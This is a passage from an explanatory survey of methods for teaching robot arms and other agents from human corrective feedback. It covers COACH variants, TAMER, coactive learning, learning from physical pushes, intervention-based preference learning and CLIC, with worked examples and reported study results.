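Giving advice requires less skill than operating the robot, because an adviser doesn't have to choose the right action at every moment. They only have to notice that an action was too large or too small, and can correct it again on the next run. The doctoral thesis *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018) reports that policies non-experts trained with COACH performed better than the same people did when they learned to operate the system remotely. The thesis covers balancing problems, two-legged soccer robots and robot arms.

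Advice can also improve on demonstrations. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, had people teach an arm to write six letters. Five participants worked with a simulated arm and five with a physical one. A camera recorded five pen-drawn demonstrations of each letter, and the robot learned a path from them. The participants then either drew five more demonstrations or watched the robot write the letter five times and corrected it with four arrow-like keys. The table shows how much each method reduced the average error:

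| Further teaching | Simulated arm | Physical arm |
|---|---|---|
| Five more demonstrations | 40% | 31% |
| One run with advice | 73% | 54% |
| Five runs with advice | 80% | 84% |

A single run with advice helped more than five extra demonstrations. However, the task suited advice because the simulation displayed the target letter beside the robot's line, so participants could see which way to move the line. For a task like handling a plate, the person has to imagine the target.

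Advice also let people reuse an old skill. Participants started from a path for "z" or "V" and taught the simulated arm to write "2" or "U". The average error fell by about 90% in the first run and 99% by the fourth.

### Combining advice with trial and error

People stop giving advice when they can no longer see anything wrong, even if the policy could still improve. Wrong advice also makes the policy worse until somebody corrects it. Celemin and colleagues addressed both problems by combining COACH with *policy search*, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy's parameters directly.

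Ordinary policy search, like the evolution strategy in the 2011 algorithm, tries random variations of the current policy and favours the best, as scored by a cost formula. In the combined method, a person can replace the random variation with advice during any rollout. The program scores the resulting policy with the same formula, so bad advice has less influence on the next policy. If the person gives no advice during a rollout, the next one uses random variation again.

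The first tests used simulated arms making a half-second movement that had to pass through a given point after 0.3 seconds. Five people gave the advice. The researchers also taught a physical arm with seven joints to play ball-in-a-cup, in which it swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. The table shows roughly how many rollouts each method needed to cut the initial cost by 95% on the simulated arms, or to catch the ball on the physical one:

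| Task | Policy search alone | Policy search with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with 2 joints | 210 | 50 |
| Arm with 10 joints | 330 | 30 |
| Arm with 50 joints | not reached in 500 | 25 |
| Ball-in-a-cup, starting from a demonstration | 60 | 15 |
| Ball-in-a-cup, starting from no movement | 170 | 20 |

Celemin and colleagues put the overall gain at 4 to 40 times, depending on the task. It was largest on the arm with the most joints, where random search has the most possibilities to try. The person corrects only the position of the arm's tip, and the program works out the joint movements. With 50 joints, the program can nearly always find a small adjustment that makes the requested change, whereas with two there may be no good way to make it, or the program may pick a very different arm position.

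The combined method did not always finish best. On the arm with two joints, policy search alone overtook it after about 280 rollouts and had cut the cost by 99.2% by the 500th, compared with 97.9% for the combined method. In ball-in-a-cup, advice alone led to a first catch soonest, about ten rollouts after a demonstration. But the teachers made little further effort once the robot could catch the ball, while the combined method kept improving until about the 70th rollout and reached the best average performance. An earlier workshop paper, *Human Corrective Advice in the Policy Search Loop*, describes the same pattern for swinging up a pendulum, where advice alone improved fastest at the start and the combination gave the best balance of speed and final result.

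The ball-in-a-cup test also showed that advice depends on what people can see. The robot learned faster with a small cup than with a large one, even though the cost formula measured the distance from the centre for both. Sitting in front of the robot, the teachers found it hard to judge whether the ball had fallen through the middle of the large cup. With the small cup, an off-centre ball hit the rim, so they could tell which way to correct the arm. Only two people taught this task, one of them a member of the research team.

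Advice during the run is less useful when the teacher can't follow what is happening. Celemin and colleagues give the example of a drone, whose movements may be too fast and complex for the teacher to correct in time. They suggest letting the teacher give feedback on a recording instead, which is close to how advice operators worked.

### Neural networks and outdated advice

The original COACH needs someone to design suitable features, which is difficult if the robot sees through a camera. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network and called the result Deep COACH, or D-COACH. When the person gives advice, the program calculates a target action,

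target = a + h · e

where a is the action the robot took. It then trains the network to produce this target in the same state. The program also stores the state and the target in a memory called a *replay buffer* and, like PEBBLE, reuses past examples many times. The buffer takes the place of H.

Replaying old advice from the buffer helped greatly. When a program acted as the teacher, D-COACH learned more with the buffer and advice that was wrong 20% of the time than with perfect advice and no buffer. Ten people also trained policies to balance a pole and drive a simulated racing car, after practicing each task for about five minutes. They got good results much sooner than DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm of the time. An experienced teacher took about 75 minutes to train a racing policy with an average score of 903, where 900 counts as solving the task.

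The method also worked on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot, which learned to drive around a track from camera images. At first, the image-processing part of the network had to learn from recordings before the advice began. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, removed this step by training the whole network during the teaching session. They used the new version to teach an arm with three joints to push an object and to follow one.

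But stored advice can become misleading as the policy improves. Suppose the arm lowers the plate at 10 centimetres per second, e is 2, and the person says "slower". The program stores a target of 8. After more advice, the arm slows to 5, which is what the person wanted. If the program then replays the old example, it pulls the speed back up towards 8, although the person had asked for less speed. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025), which introduces a more recent method, CLIC, gives the same explanation. An absolute correction would not have this problem, because the person would have given a target of 5, which would still be right.

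D-COACH limits the damage by keeping only recent advice, up to 200 examples in the pole task and 1,000 in the racing task. However, a neural network that trains only on recent examples tends to forget what it learned earlier. *Towards Corrective Deep Imitation Learning in Data Intensive Environments* (López Bosque, 2021) proposed Batch Deep COACH, a way to keep all the advice.

The batch version stores the state, the action and the direction of the advice instead of a target. A second neural network, H(s, a), learns to predict the person's advice about action a in state s. To replay an old example, the program takes only the state from the buffer and finds the current policy's action there. It then uses H to predict the advice for that action and calculates a new target. In the plate example, H might predict −1 at a speed of 10, roughly 0 at 5, and +1 at 2. Replaying the old example then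 no longer raises the speed when the arm is too fast, and may correct an arm that has become too slow. Wout and colleagues had already included the action in their model of the person's advice, but they used that model to set the step size and to decide when to ask for advice.

López Bosque compared the two versions on three simulated tasks: sliding a puck, opening a drawer and pressing a button. The batch version usually did better, most clearly when the policy received the objects' absolute positions, which made the tasks harder to learn than relative positions did. Switching from relative to absolute positions reduced D-COACH's success rate by about 20 percentage points on all three tasks, but reduced the batch version's by only about 5 points on the puck and drawer tasks. A program supplied the advice and never made a mistake, so H had cleaner data than a person would provide. In a separate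 test, a person with a joystick used the batch version to teach a physical arm to push a box to a target and to park it between two others, but this test did not compare it with D-COACH.

### Praise also depends on what the robot does now

"Slower" is relative to the robot's current speed, so its meaning changes as the robot improves. Evaluative feedback might seem more stable, since a good action should remain good, and TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) relies on this assumption. The person presses a button for "good" or "bad" during the run, and the program learns to predict the feedback for each action in each state. The robot then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, without planning ahead.

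MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested the assumption by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Some participants had a "bad" dog that walked straight across the green squares, some an "alright" dog that took a needlessly long detour, and some a "good" dog that took the shortest permitted route. After two runs of this behaviour, every dog took the long detour on its third run. The participants rated each step from −50, for severe punishment, to 50, for high praise. These are their ratings of the first step of the third run, which was identical for all the dogs:

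| Behaviour in the first two runs | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback is *policy-dependent*, meaning it reflects how an action compares with what the learner usually does. The researchers had told participants how good their dog was and shown them examples, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary training.

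They modelled this kind of feedback with the advantage, which here compares an action with what the policy currently does instead of with the best policy. Suppose that dropping the plate is worth 0, lowering it at medium speed 0.6, and lowering it gently 1. If the arm nearly always drops the plate, medium speed has an advantage of about 0.6 and deserves praise. If the arm nearly always lowers it gently, medium speed has an advantage of about −0.4 and deserves criticism. Gentle lowering then has an advantage of about zero, which fits the observation that people give less praise once a robot has learned what they want.

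The dog experiment only partly supports this model. An "alright" dog that took its usual detour had an advantage of zero, but people gave it a clearly negative rating. They may have been punishing the lack of improvement, which the advantage does not measure.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea and named it Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Its acronym is also COACH, but it is unrelated to corrective advice. The person gives a number F for how good the action was, and the policy's parameters change by

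Δθ = α · F · ∇ log π(a | s)

so positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Unlike corrective advice, F doesn't show which way to change the action.

The difference from TAMER matters when praise becomes weaker. Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 5 if the robot stays still and 3 if it moves forward. The robot stays, and the person gives a single reward of 1. TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, and once that prediction falls below 3, the robot moves forward. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of reversal on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, by rewarding it for staying. In their own algorithm, by contrast, any positive feedback strengthens the action.

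The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with the new algorithm, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but not the two that combined earlier lessons. One of the researchers, a skilled trainer, did all the training, so these results don't show how an ordinary user would do.

Later work has qualified the claim that COACH converges. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that the algorithm can learn poor behaviour whether people's feedback reflects the reward, the policy they want or the advantage. They proposed a variant, E-COACH, and proved that it converges for all three. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes another neural version of COACH, also called Deep COACH. It too replays stored feedback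 from earlier policies, and it adjusts the weight of each example according to how likely the current policy is to take the same action.

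## Reading a correction as a comparison

D-COACH turned the advice "slower" into a target speed for the robot to copy. A program can also treat a correction as the answer to a comparison. Suppose a robot arm carries a plate 40 centimetres above the table, and a person pushes it down to 25. A program that imitates the person will learn to carry plates at 25 centimetres, while one that treats the push as a comparison learns only that the person prefers 25 to 40. This weaker conclusion may be more accurate, because the person may have stopped pushing once the height was acceptable and might prefer 10. The comparison also takes no extra effort, since the robot's own plan is the rejected option.

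### Coactive learning

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, applied this reading to robot arms. They adapted *coactive learning*, in which a user repeatedly improves on whatever the computer proposes. A planner generates a set of possible paths for the arm. The program scores each path with a weighted sum of its features, φ, and proposes the one with the highest score. The user accepts it or supplies a better one, and the weights then change by the difference in features:

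w ← w + φ(improved path) − φ(proposed path)

Suppose the program describes each path for the plate by its distance from a person at the table and by its directness, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and proposes path A, but the user picks path B. B scores 0.3 more for distance and 0.2 less for directness, so the weights become 0.5 and 0.6:

| Path | Distance from the person | Directness | Score before | Score after |
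|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The program now proposes path C, which the user has never picked. If C is too long a detour, the next correction will move the weights back. Unlike a Bradley–Terry update, the coactive update always uses the full difference, even when the weights already predicted the user's answer.

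Small corrections are enough for this to work. Jain and colleagues measure *regret*, which here means how far the proposed paths fall short of the best available ones, on average, by the user's own standards. Suppose each correction closes at least a fraction α of that gap. They showed that after T corrections, the expected regret is at most proportional to

1/(α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ

where ξₜ is the amount by which correction t misses this standard. If corrections close a tenth of the gap instead of all of it, the first term takes 100 times as many corrections to fall to the same level, but it still approaches zero. The second term does not, if users' corrections are consistently biased.

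To test the method, an expert rated 1,300 paths for 16 supermarket checkout tasks, such as moving a knife near a customer. The features covered the arm's posture, the object's movement and the things it passed. Objects had labels such as "sharp" or "fragile", which let the program apply what it had learned to new objects. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the program's first choice averaged 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Hand-written rules scored 0.57. A method that treated every correction as the best possible path scored 0.45, because it accumulated contradictory examples. This result supports treating a correction only as better than the path the program proposed.

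Five people from outside the project then trained a Baxter robot on ten tasks. They could go through a ranked list of simulated paths and click on the first one that was better than the robot's choice, or move a point on the path by guiding the arm by hand. On average, they used the list about three times and guided the arm twice per task, and each task took 5.5 minutes. They rated their own results 3.8 out of 5. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) later extended the work to a second robot and a third form of feedback.

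### Learning from a push

In the Baxter study, people corrected a plan before the robot carried it out. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, wanted a push during a task to change how the robot did the rest of it. Robots usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way and then returns to its planned path, so a person who wants the plate lower has to keep pushing until the arm arrives.

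A push happens at one moment, so the program first has to estimate the whole path the person had in mind. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push and spreads the change smoothly along it. It then updates the weights, θ:

θ ← θ + η [ Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path) ]

where Φ adds up the features along a path and η is the step size. The robot plans a new path with the new weights and repeats the process for as long as the person pushes. After a downward push, the arm stays low when the person lets go.

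This is the coactive update with a step size, but Bajcsy and colleagues derived it differently. They assumed that people are more likely to make pushes that improve the task a lot for little effort, then looked for the weights that best explained the pushes. Both lines of reasoning lead to the same rule, which is some reason to trust it.

In a user study, people pushed a seven-jointed arm to correct it when it carried a cup at an angle, carried it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. In all three tasks, participants spent less effort and less time pushing when the arm learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original path. The arm that didn't learn was bound to need more pushing, so this comparison is an easy test. The researchers also showed participants what the robot should do, so the study tests whether people can convey a given goal by pushing, not whether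 the robot can discover a preference of their own.

### One push, several explanations

A push usually changes several features at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) give the example of a person who drags an arm away from a laptop. This also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture. If a cup stands beside the laptop, the coactive update raises the weight on distance from both, so the robot will then avoid cups everywhere.

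Two earlier remedies modify the update itself. A 2018 study by Bajcsy and colleagues reduced unintended learning by updating only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. Another method estimates how well the robot's features explain a correction, in case the person cares about something the robot has no feature for.

Ngui and colleagues instead let the person correct the scene. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion doesn't change, the reason for the edit must involve the object the person moved. Each edit produces a series of scenes, from bad to acceptable, and the software learns from them with a Bradley–Terry loss.

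In a test with a cup next to the laptop, no model trained on corrections made by dragging the arm learned that the laptop was the problem. With edits that moved the laptop away, one of the models learned roughly the right area to avoid. People can also use scene edits to express a preference such as "keep the cup away from the laptop", which no movement of the arm can convey. The researchers made all the edits themselves, so the study does not show how easily other people could make them.

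### What the timing of a correction reveals

The timing of a correction is also informative. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-jointed Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. They extracted comparisons from before and after each *intervention*, the point at which the person took over.

After the intervention, the software compares the corrected path with the rest of the robot's plan. It can make a single comparison using the average value of each path, or it can stretch both paths to 30 points and compare them point by point.

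The software assumes that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the person intervened. If the person stops the arm after five seconds and the log has ten time steps per second, each of the 50 steps counts as better than the next, which gives 49 comparisons. Comparing every earlier step with every later one would give 1,225, but this worked less well. Wang and Fitzgerald also tried a version that assumes the behaviour first improves and then declines, so the software has to estimate where the peak was.

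A small neural network learned to value the robot's behaviour from these comparisons, and the researchers tested it in two ways. First, it had to infer where the person wanted the object to go. For every point on a 1-centimetre grid, the program calculated how well the comparisons fitted that point as the goal. The *divergence* in the table measures how far the resulting probabilities were from a narrow peak around the true goal, where zero is a perfect match. Second, a program had to use the values of recent time steps to predict how soon the person would intervene.

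| Source of the comparisons | Divergence | Average error in timing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected and planned paths, compared as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected and planned paths, compared step by step | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Improvement, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

Stepwise comparisons were far better than whole-path comparisons for inferring the goal, probably because averaging over a path hides where the person changed it. The decline before the intervention best predicted its timing. When Wang and Fitzgerald kept one value function for each source and used both, the combination did about as well on each test as the best single source. It also worked well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. With a weighted sum in place of the neural network, every divergence was above 1.5.

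The software knew the true goal during training and adjusted its values until the comparisons pointed to that goal. The first test therefore shows how much each kind of comparison reveals about the goal, but is weaker evidence of whether the values match what people care about. The second test included only runs in which somebody intervened, so it does not show how often the program would give a false alarm. Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a robot on the learned values, so it is still unknown whether those values would lead to better behaviour or fewer corrections.

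### Extending one intervention to the next few moments

Other researchers have used interventions to train policies directly. The usual method is to imitate the person's actions, but only in the states where they intervened. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends each intervention to states the robot would have reached if nobody had stepped in.

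In the driving simulator, the program predicts once a second where the car will go over the next ten time steps if it repeats its current action. The screen shows this path, and the person takes over if it looks dangerous. The program then records that the person's action is better than the robot's in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. When L is 4, each moment of human control gives five comparisons. The program trains the policy directly on these comparisons, as in contrastive preference learning.

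Suppose the plate-carrying arm is moving right towards a glass, and the person steers it left. Without the correction, the arm would be closer to the glass two steps later, and steering left would still be better than carrying on. Ten steps later it might have passed the glass, and steering left could cause a collision. The correction should therefore extend far enough to cover the dangerous states, but not so far that it produces false comparisons. In the driving task, four steps worked best.

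The comparison matters because the person's action in the predicted states may be only better than the robot's, not right. In driving tests with a program as the teacher, policies trained with both these comparisons and ordinary imitation succeeded in 81% of runs. Imitation alone succeeded in 42%, and also imitating the person's action in the predicted states, without the comparison, lowered this to 36%. Comparisons alone succeeded in only 4%, which fits the earlier finding that a comparison leaves most of the policy undetermined.

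The table shows the main results, alongside Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), the next best method:

| Simulated task | Teacher | Steps under the teacher's control | Success | Steps with PVP | Success with PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | People | 2,900 of 10,000 | 76% | 4,900 of 10,000 | 46% |
| Wiping a table | Program | 200 of 2,000 | 80% | 2,300 of 4,000 | 58% |
| Fitting a ring over a peg | Program | 48,000 of 200,000 | 51% | 49,000 of 200,000 | 35% |

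Training the driving policy took 12 minutes. At wiping the table, the robot came close to its teacher, a program that succeeded 84% of the time. However, only five people took part, all with driving licences and video game experience, and Cai and colleagues did not test a physical robot.

In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) brought the preview to a real arm. The operator wears a headset that draws the arm's next 1.5 seconds of movement in the room. While the operator is in control, the policy keeps predicting movements without carrying them out. The program pairs each rejected prediction with what the arm did over the next 1.5 seconds from the same position, so it does not have to assume that one corrective action suits several later states.

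With five episodes of corrections, this raised average success over four tasks to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, which imitates people's interventions. With a vision-language-action model on three of the tasks, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Part of the gain came from the preview, which HG-DAgger's operators did not have. In the tests with the fewest demonstrations, when both methods learned from the same early corrections, this method averaged 54% and HG-DAgger 40%.

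### Combining interventions with trial and error

A policy that learns only from interventions cannot improve beyond them. Two systems from 2026 also let a physical arm practise by reinforcement learning, and reward it only for completing the task. Both use a *critic*, a neural network that predicts the return that follows an action.

*OHP-RL* stores the person's action and the action it replaced. The policy then learns to move towards the first and away from the second, in addition to seeking the reward. A second network, the *gate*, sets how strongly the comparison counts in each state. Its target in states where a person intervened is

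σ( Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, policy's current action) )

where Q is the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts 0.9 for the person's action and 0.2 for the policy's, the target is 0.67. Once the policy's own action is equally good, it falls to 0.5. In states where nobody has intervened, training pulls the gate towards zero.

The researchers tested the system on a Franka arm. The table compares the success rates of the system and two other methods, all without human help. SIL-RI adds imitation of the interventions to reinforcement learning, and HIL-SERL mainly stores the interventions with the robot's other experience.

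| Task | OHP-RL | SIL-RI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Pushing a ball | 70% | 46% | 36% |
| Moving a sandbag | 68% | 66% | 16% |

People intervened less as training went on, although the researchers report only curves, not totals. The gate seems to matter, since a fixed weight of 0.5 reduced success on the bell task to 76%. Comparisons without the task reward led to only 34% success.

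On the sandbag task, the researchers also had people move the arm to a safe area instead of towards the goal. Success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL, but from 66% to 30% with SIL-RI. A robot that imitates the correction learns to go to the safe area, while one that treats it as a comparison learns only that the safe area is better than what it was about to do.

*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a side effect of human intervention. Suppose the arm fumbles with a plate, a person takes over, and the plate ends up on the mat. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits every earlier step for this success, including the fumbling.

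Their system, PACT, uses each takeover as one comparison to remove the undeserved credit. A small network trained on 20 demonstrations estimates progress on the task and finds where it reversed before the takeover. If the critic rates the robot's rejected action above the person's, PACT lowers the values of the steps in that stretch, with larger reductions for later steps because they are more likely to have caused the takeover. With ratings of 0.7 and 0.5, it subtracts the full difference of 0.2 from the last step, about 0.045 from the middle one and 0.01 from the first. The policy also learns directly to prefer the person's action.

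Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on a six-jointed Galaxea arm:

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Steps under human control, HIL-SERL | Steps under human control, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster handle | 85% | 95% | 43.6% | 19.1% |
| Inserting a block | 73% | 90% | 45.3% | 32.5% |
| Picking up a banana | 67% | 95% | 35.8% | 26.1% |
| Moving an aubergine to a plate | 55% | 70% | 54.9% | 36.6% |
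| Moving a part between pegs | 10% | 62.5% | 56.0% | 47.2% |
| Average | 58.0% | 82.5% | 47.1% | 32.3% |

Average training time also fell, from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. On the block task, success after 30 minutes was 60% without the credit adjustment and 80% without the direct comparison, so most of the gain came from the adjustment. The person still controlled the arm for about a third of the training steps, which is much more work than answering an occasional query.

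### When a correction is not a preference

All these methods assume that the person meant to correct the robot and managed to do it. *Physical interaction as communication* (2021), a later article on learning from pushes, describes such contact only as "often intentional". An accidental push can do a lot of harm because the update grows with the size of the push. If height is one of the features, knocking the arm down by 30 centimetres changes the weight on height about six times as much as a deliberate nudge of 5 centimetres. *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) presents a method that withstands noisy and unexpected corrections.

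The interface can also prevent people from showing what they want. In Jain and colleagues' ranked list, users could choose only from paths the planner had generated, and they relied more on guiding the arm by hand as the tasks got harder. But someone lowering the gripper by hand may also accidentally swing the elbow towards a vase, and the software will count the elbow's new position as part of the preference.

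People may also push a robot to see how it reacts, or hold it aside while they reach for a glass, without wanting it to repeat the resulting path. The studies discouraged this behaviour with instructions that people don't get at home. Bajcsy and colleagues asked participants to intervene as little as possible, and Cai and colleagues told theirs to step in only when the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or different from what they wanted.

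Some corrections make sense only as part of a series. To get a plate past a lamp, a person might first lift the robot's arm and then lower it on the other side. Taken alone, the lift suggests that the person wants plates carried high above the table. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) criticises earlier methods for treating each correction as independent.

The timing of a correction is also uncertain evidence because, as Wang and Fitzgerald point out, people's decisions to intervene don't always match whether the robot is failing. If somebody takes over from a robot that was doing well, a method that assumes a steady decline will treat good behaviour as a series of bad examples. PACT is partly protected against this because it removes credit only where its own estimate of progress has fallen. OHP-RL's gate gives a comparison less weight when the critic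 rates the policy's action above the person's, but the critic may also be wrong early in training.

Jiang and colleagues' results show how badly the comparison reading can fail even when people correct the robot on purpose. They trained policies on early corrections, made with the preview, on late ones, made without it, and on a mixture of the two. These are the average success rates over four tasks, with 25 trials per task:

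| Training method | Late corrections | Early corrections | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Comparisons | 31% | 54% | 12% |

The mixture was the best data for imitation and by far the worst for comparisons. This may be because late corrections often begin by backing away from a mistake, while early ones go straight on with the task. The two kinds would then favour opposite movements from similar positions. A policy that imitates can learn both, but a comparison also pushes the policy away from the rejected movement, which another correction may have favoured.

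## Comparisons and corrections weighed against each other

Treating a correction as a comparison discards some of its information. Someone who tells a robot arm to lower a plate more slowly has rejected the current speed and also said which way to change it. Whether that extra information is worth having depends on how hard it is for the person to give.

### What each kind of feedback requires

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues order four ways of teaching a robot by the expertise they require. Writing a reward requires the most, because the person has to put a value on every state. Demonstrating the task comes next, then improving a rollout, and finally saying which of two rollouts is better. The robot has to do more as the person does less. It only has to compute the best policy when given a reward, but when given comparisons it has to estimate the person's utility function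 and choose which rollouts to show.

A person who improves a rollout also does some of the robot's exploring. If no rollout so far has set the plate down gently, ranking them won't show the robot how to do it, but a person can guide the arm through a gentle landing. Akrour and colleagues note that this helps with the main difficulty of interactive optimisation, which is that a search can settle on behaviour that is better than similar behaviour but not the best overall.

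The paper argues for its ordering of feedback types on the basis of expertise but does not test it. Expertise also differs from effort, since a person may need little knowledge to rank two rollouts but have to watch dozens of them. The ordering also leaves out simple advice such as "slower", which requires a person to know how the motion should change but not to provide a better path.

The number of possible answers roughly indicates how much the robot can learn from each one. A comparison provides at most one bit. If a robot has six adjustable settings and the person can ask for more or less of any one, there are 12 possible answers, which provide up to 3.6 bits. If each setting has ten possible values and the person specifies all six, there are a million possible answers, which provide up to 20 bits. Careless or predictable answers provide less information.

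*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) contains a proof that seems to point the other way. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, Φ, so each answer limits the possible weights, w:

w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) ≥ 0

A correction and the rollout it replaces start in the same state, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories. Comparisons can therefore provide every constraint that corrections can, and more, so they leave less doubt about the weights. But the proof covers every comparison a person could make, so it does not show which kind of feedback is more useful when the person gives only ten answers. Many of the additional comparisons are also hard to judge fairly because the rollouts start in different states.

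### One correction, three readings

The difference is easiest to see with a single number, such as the speed of one joint on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose the best speed is 0.45. The robot moves at 0.2 and the teacher says "more". Later it moves at 0.6 and the teacher says "less". If the program assumes that each piece of advice means a change of 0.1, it can interpret the advice in three ways:

| Interpretation | "More" at 0.2 | "Less" at 0.6 |
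|---|---|---|
| Exact label | The speed should be 0.3 | The speed should be 0.5 |
| Comparison | 0.3 is better than 0.2 | 0.5 is better than 0.6 |
| Set | The speed should be above 0.2 | The speed should be below 0.6 |

The two labels contradict each other and both are wrong, which is why D-COACH has trouble with outdated advice. Both comparisons are true, but they constrain the policy too little. A policy that chooses 0.3 twice as often as 0.2, and 0.5 twice as often as 0.6, satisfies both even if it nearly always chooses −0.8. The two sets overlap between 0.2 and 0.6, a range that excludes −0.8 and includes the best speed.

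### How CLIC builds and uses the sets

*From Action Labels to Sets*, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, turns this third interpretation into an algorithm called CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections).

Most robot actions have several dimensions, so a set needs a shape. CLIC could accept every action that is closer to the corrected action than to the robot's own, but this would include about half of all possible actions. It therefore narrows the set to a cone that opens in the direction of the correction. An angle, α, sets the width of the cone, and its tip is at

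(1 − ε)aʳ + εaʰ

where aʳ is the robot's action, aʰ is the corrected action, and ε is a number from 0 up to 1. In the example, ε = 0 puts the tip at 0.2, and ε = 0.5 puts it at 0.25.

When the person supplies the action itself, CLIC can use a smaller set, a ball around aʰ with a radius of (1 − ε) times the distance from aʳ to aʰ. If the robot moves at 0.2, the person supplies 0.5 and ε is 0.5, the ball runs from 0.35 to 0.65. As ε approaches 1, the ball shrinks to the single point aʰ and the method becomes ordinary imitation.

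CLIC does not store the overlap between sets, since a robot rarely receives two corrections in exactly the same state. Instead, its neural network accumulates the effect of all the corrections and applies them to similar states. For each correction, the program samples actions from the current policy and gives each one a membership score, which is high inside the set and low outside it. It then trains the policy towards a target:

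target probability ∝ membership score × current probability

Suppose there are only three candidate speeds, and the membership score is 0.9 inside a set and 0.1 outside. If training reaches the target each time, the probabilities change as follows:

| Speed | At the start | After "more" at 0.2 | After "less" at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 54% | 79% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 36% | 6% |

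Because the scores never reach zero, one wrong correction makes the best action less likely but does not exclude it permanently. A version of CLIC that left out the current probability and weighted every sampled action in the set equally did much worse, because a set usually still contains many bad actions.

The proof that the overlap eventually contains only optimal actions covers only a single state with one connected region of optimal actions. It also assumes that the robot keeps trying actions from the overlap, that the teacher has some chance of correcting each bad action, and that every set contains at least one optimal action.

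### Accurate, noisy and partial corrections

The researchers tested CLIC on four simulated tasks, including picking up a can and lifting an object with two arms. A program acted as the teacher and corrected the robot when its action was too far from the program's own. The table compares CLIC with a diffusion policy, which copies the corrected actions as exact labels, and with Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which learns only that the corrected action is better than the robot's. The figures are average success rates:

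| Feedback | CLIC, cones | CLIC, balls | Diffusion policy | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate actions | 95% | 97% | 96% | 11% |
| Actions with random noise | 91% | 94% | 34% | 4% |
| Actions 45° off in direction | 88% | 96% | 30% | 0% |
| Direction only | 93% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| One arm corrected at a time (one task) | 99% | 92% | 90% | 0% |

Exact labels work well when they are right, so sets mainly protect against imperfect feedback. Ambient DP, a diffusion policy designed for corrupted data, did better under noise than an ordinary diffusion policy, averaging 79% and 71% in the two noisy tests, but it still did worse than CLIC. It never succeeded when the teacher gave only directions.

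The figures for PVP need more caution, because it did considerably better in Cai and colleagues' driving and table-wiping tests than in the CLIC tests. In the CLIC tests, it trained a very flexible policy that can favour several unrelated actions at once, and comparisons leave such a policy largely unconstrained. Comparisons work better when the policy has a single peak of fixed width, because making action 0.3 more likely than action 0.2 then moves the whole peak. A simplified version of CLIC with this kind of policy averaged 65% when the teacher gave only directions, compared with 39% for D-COACH.

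CLIC must also be configured for the kind of feedback it receives. When the feedback gives only directions, the ball surrounds a target that the program made up, so the ball often excludes the best action and success falls to zero. On one task, success also depended on the cone's width. It declined when the cone was wider than 120 degrees with accurate feedback, or narrower than 90 degrees with directions that were 45 degrees off.

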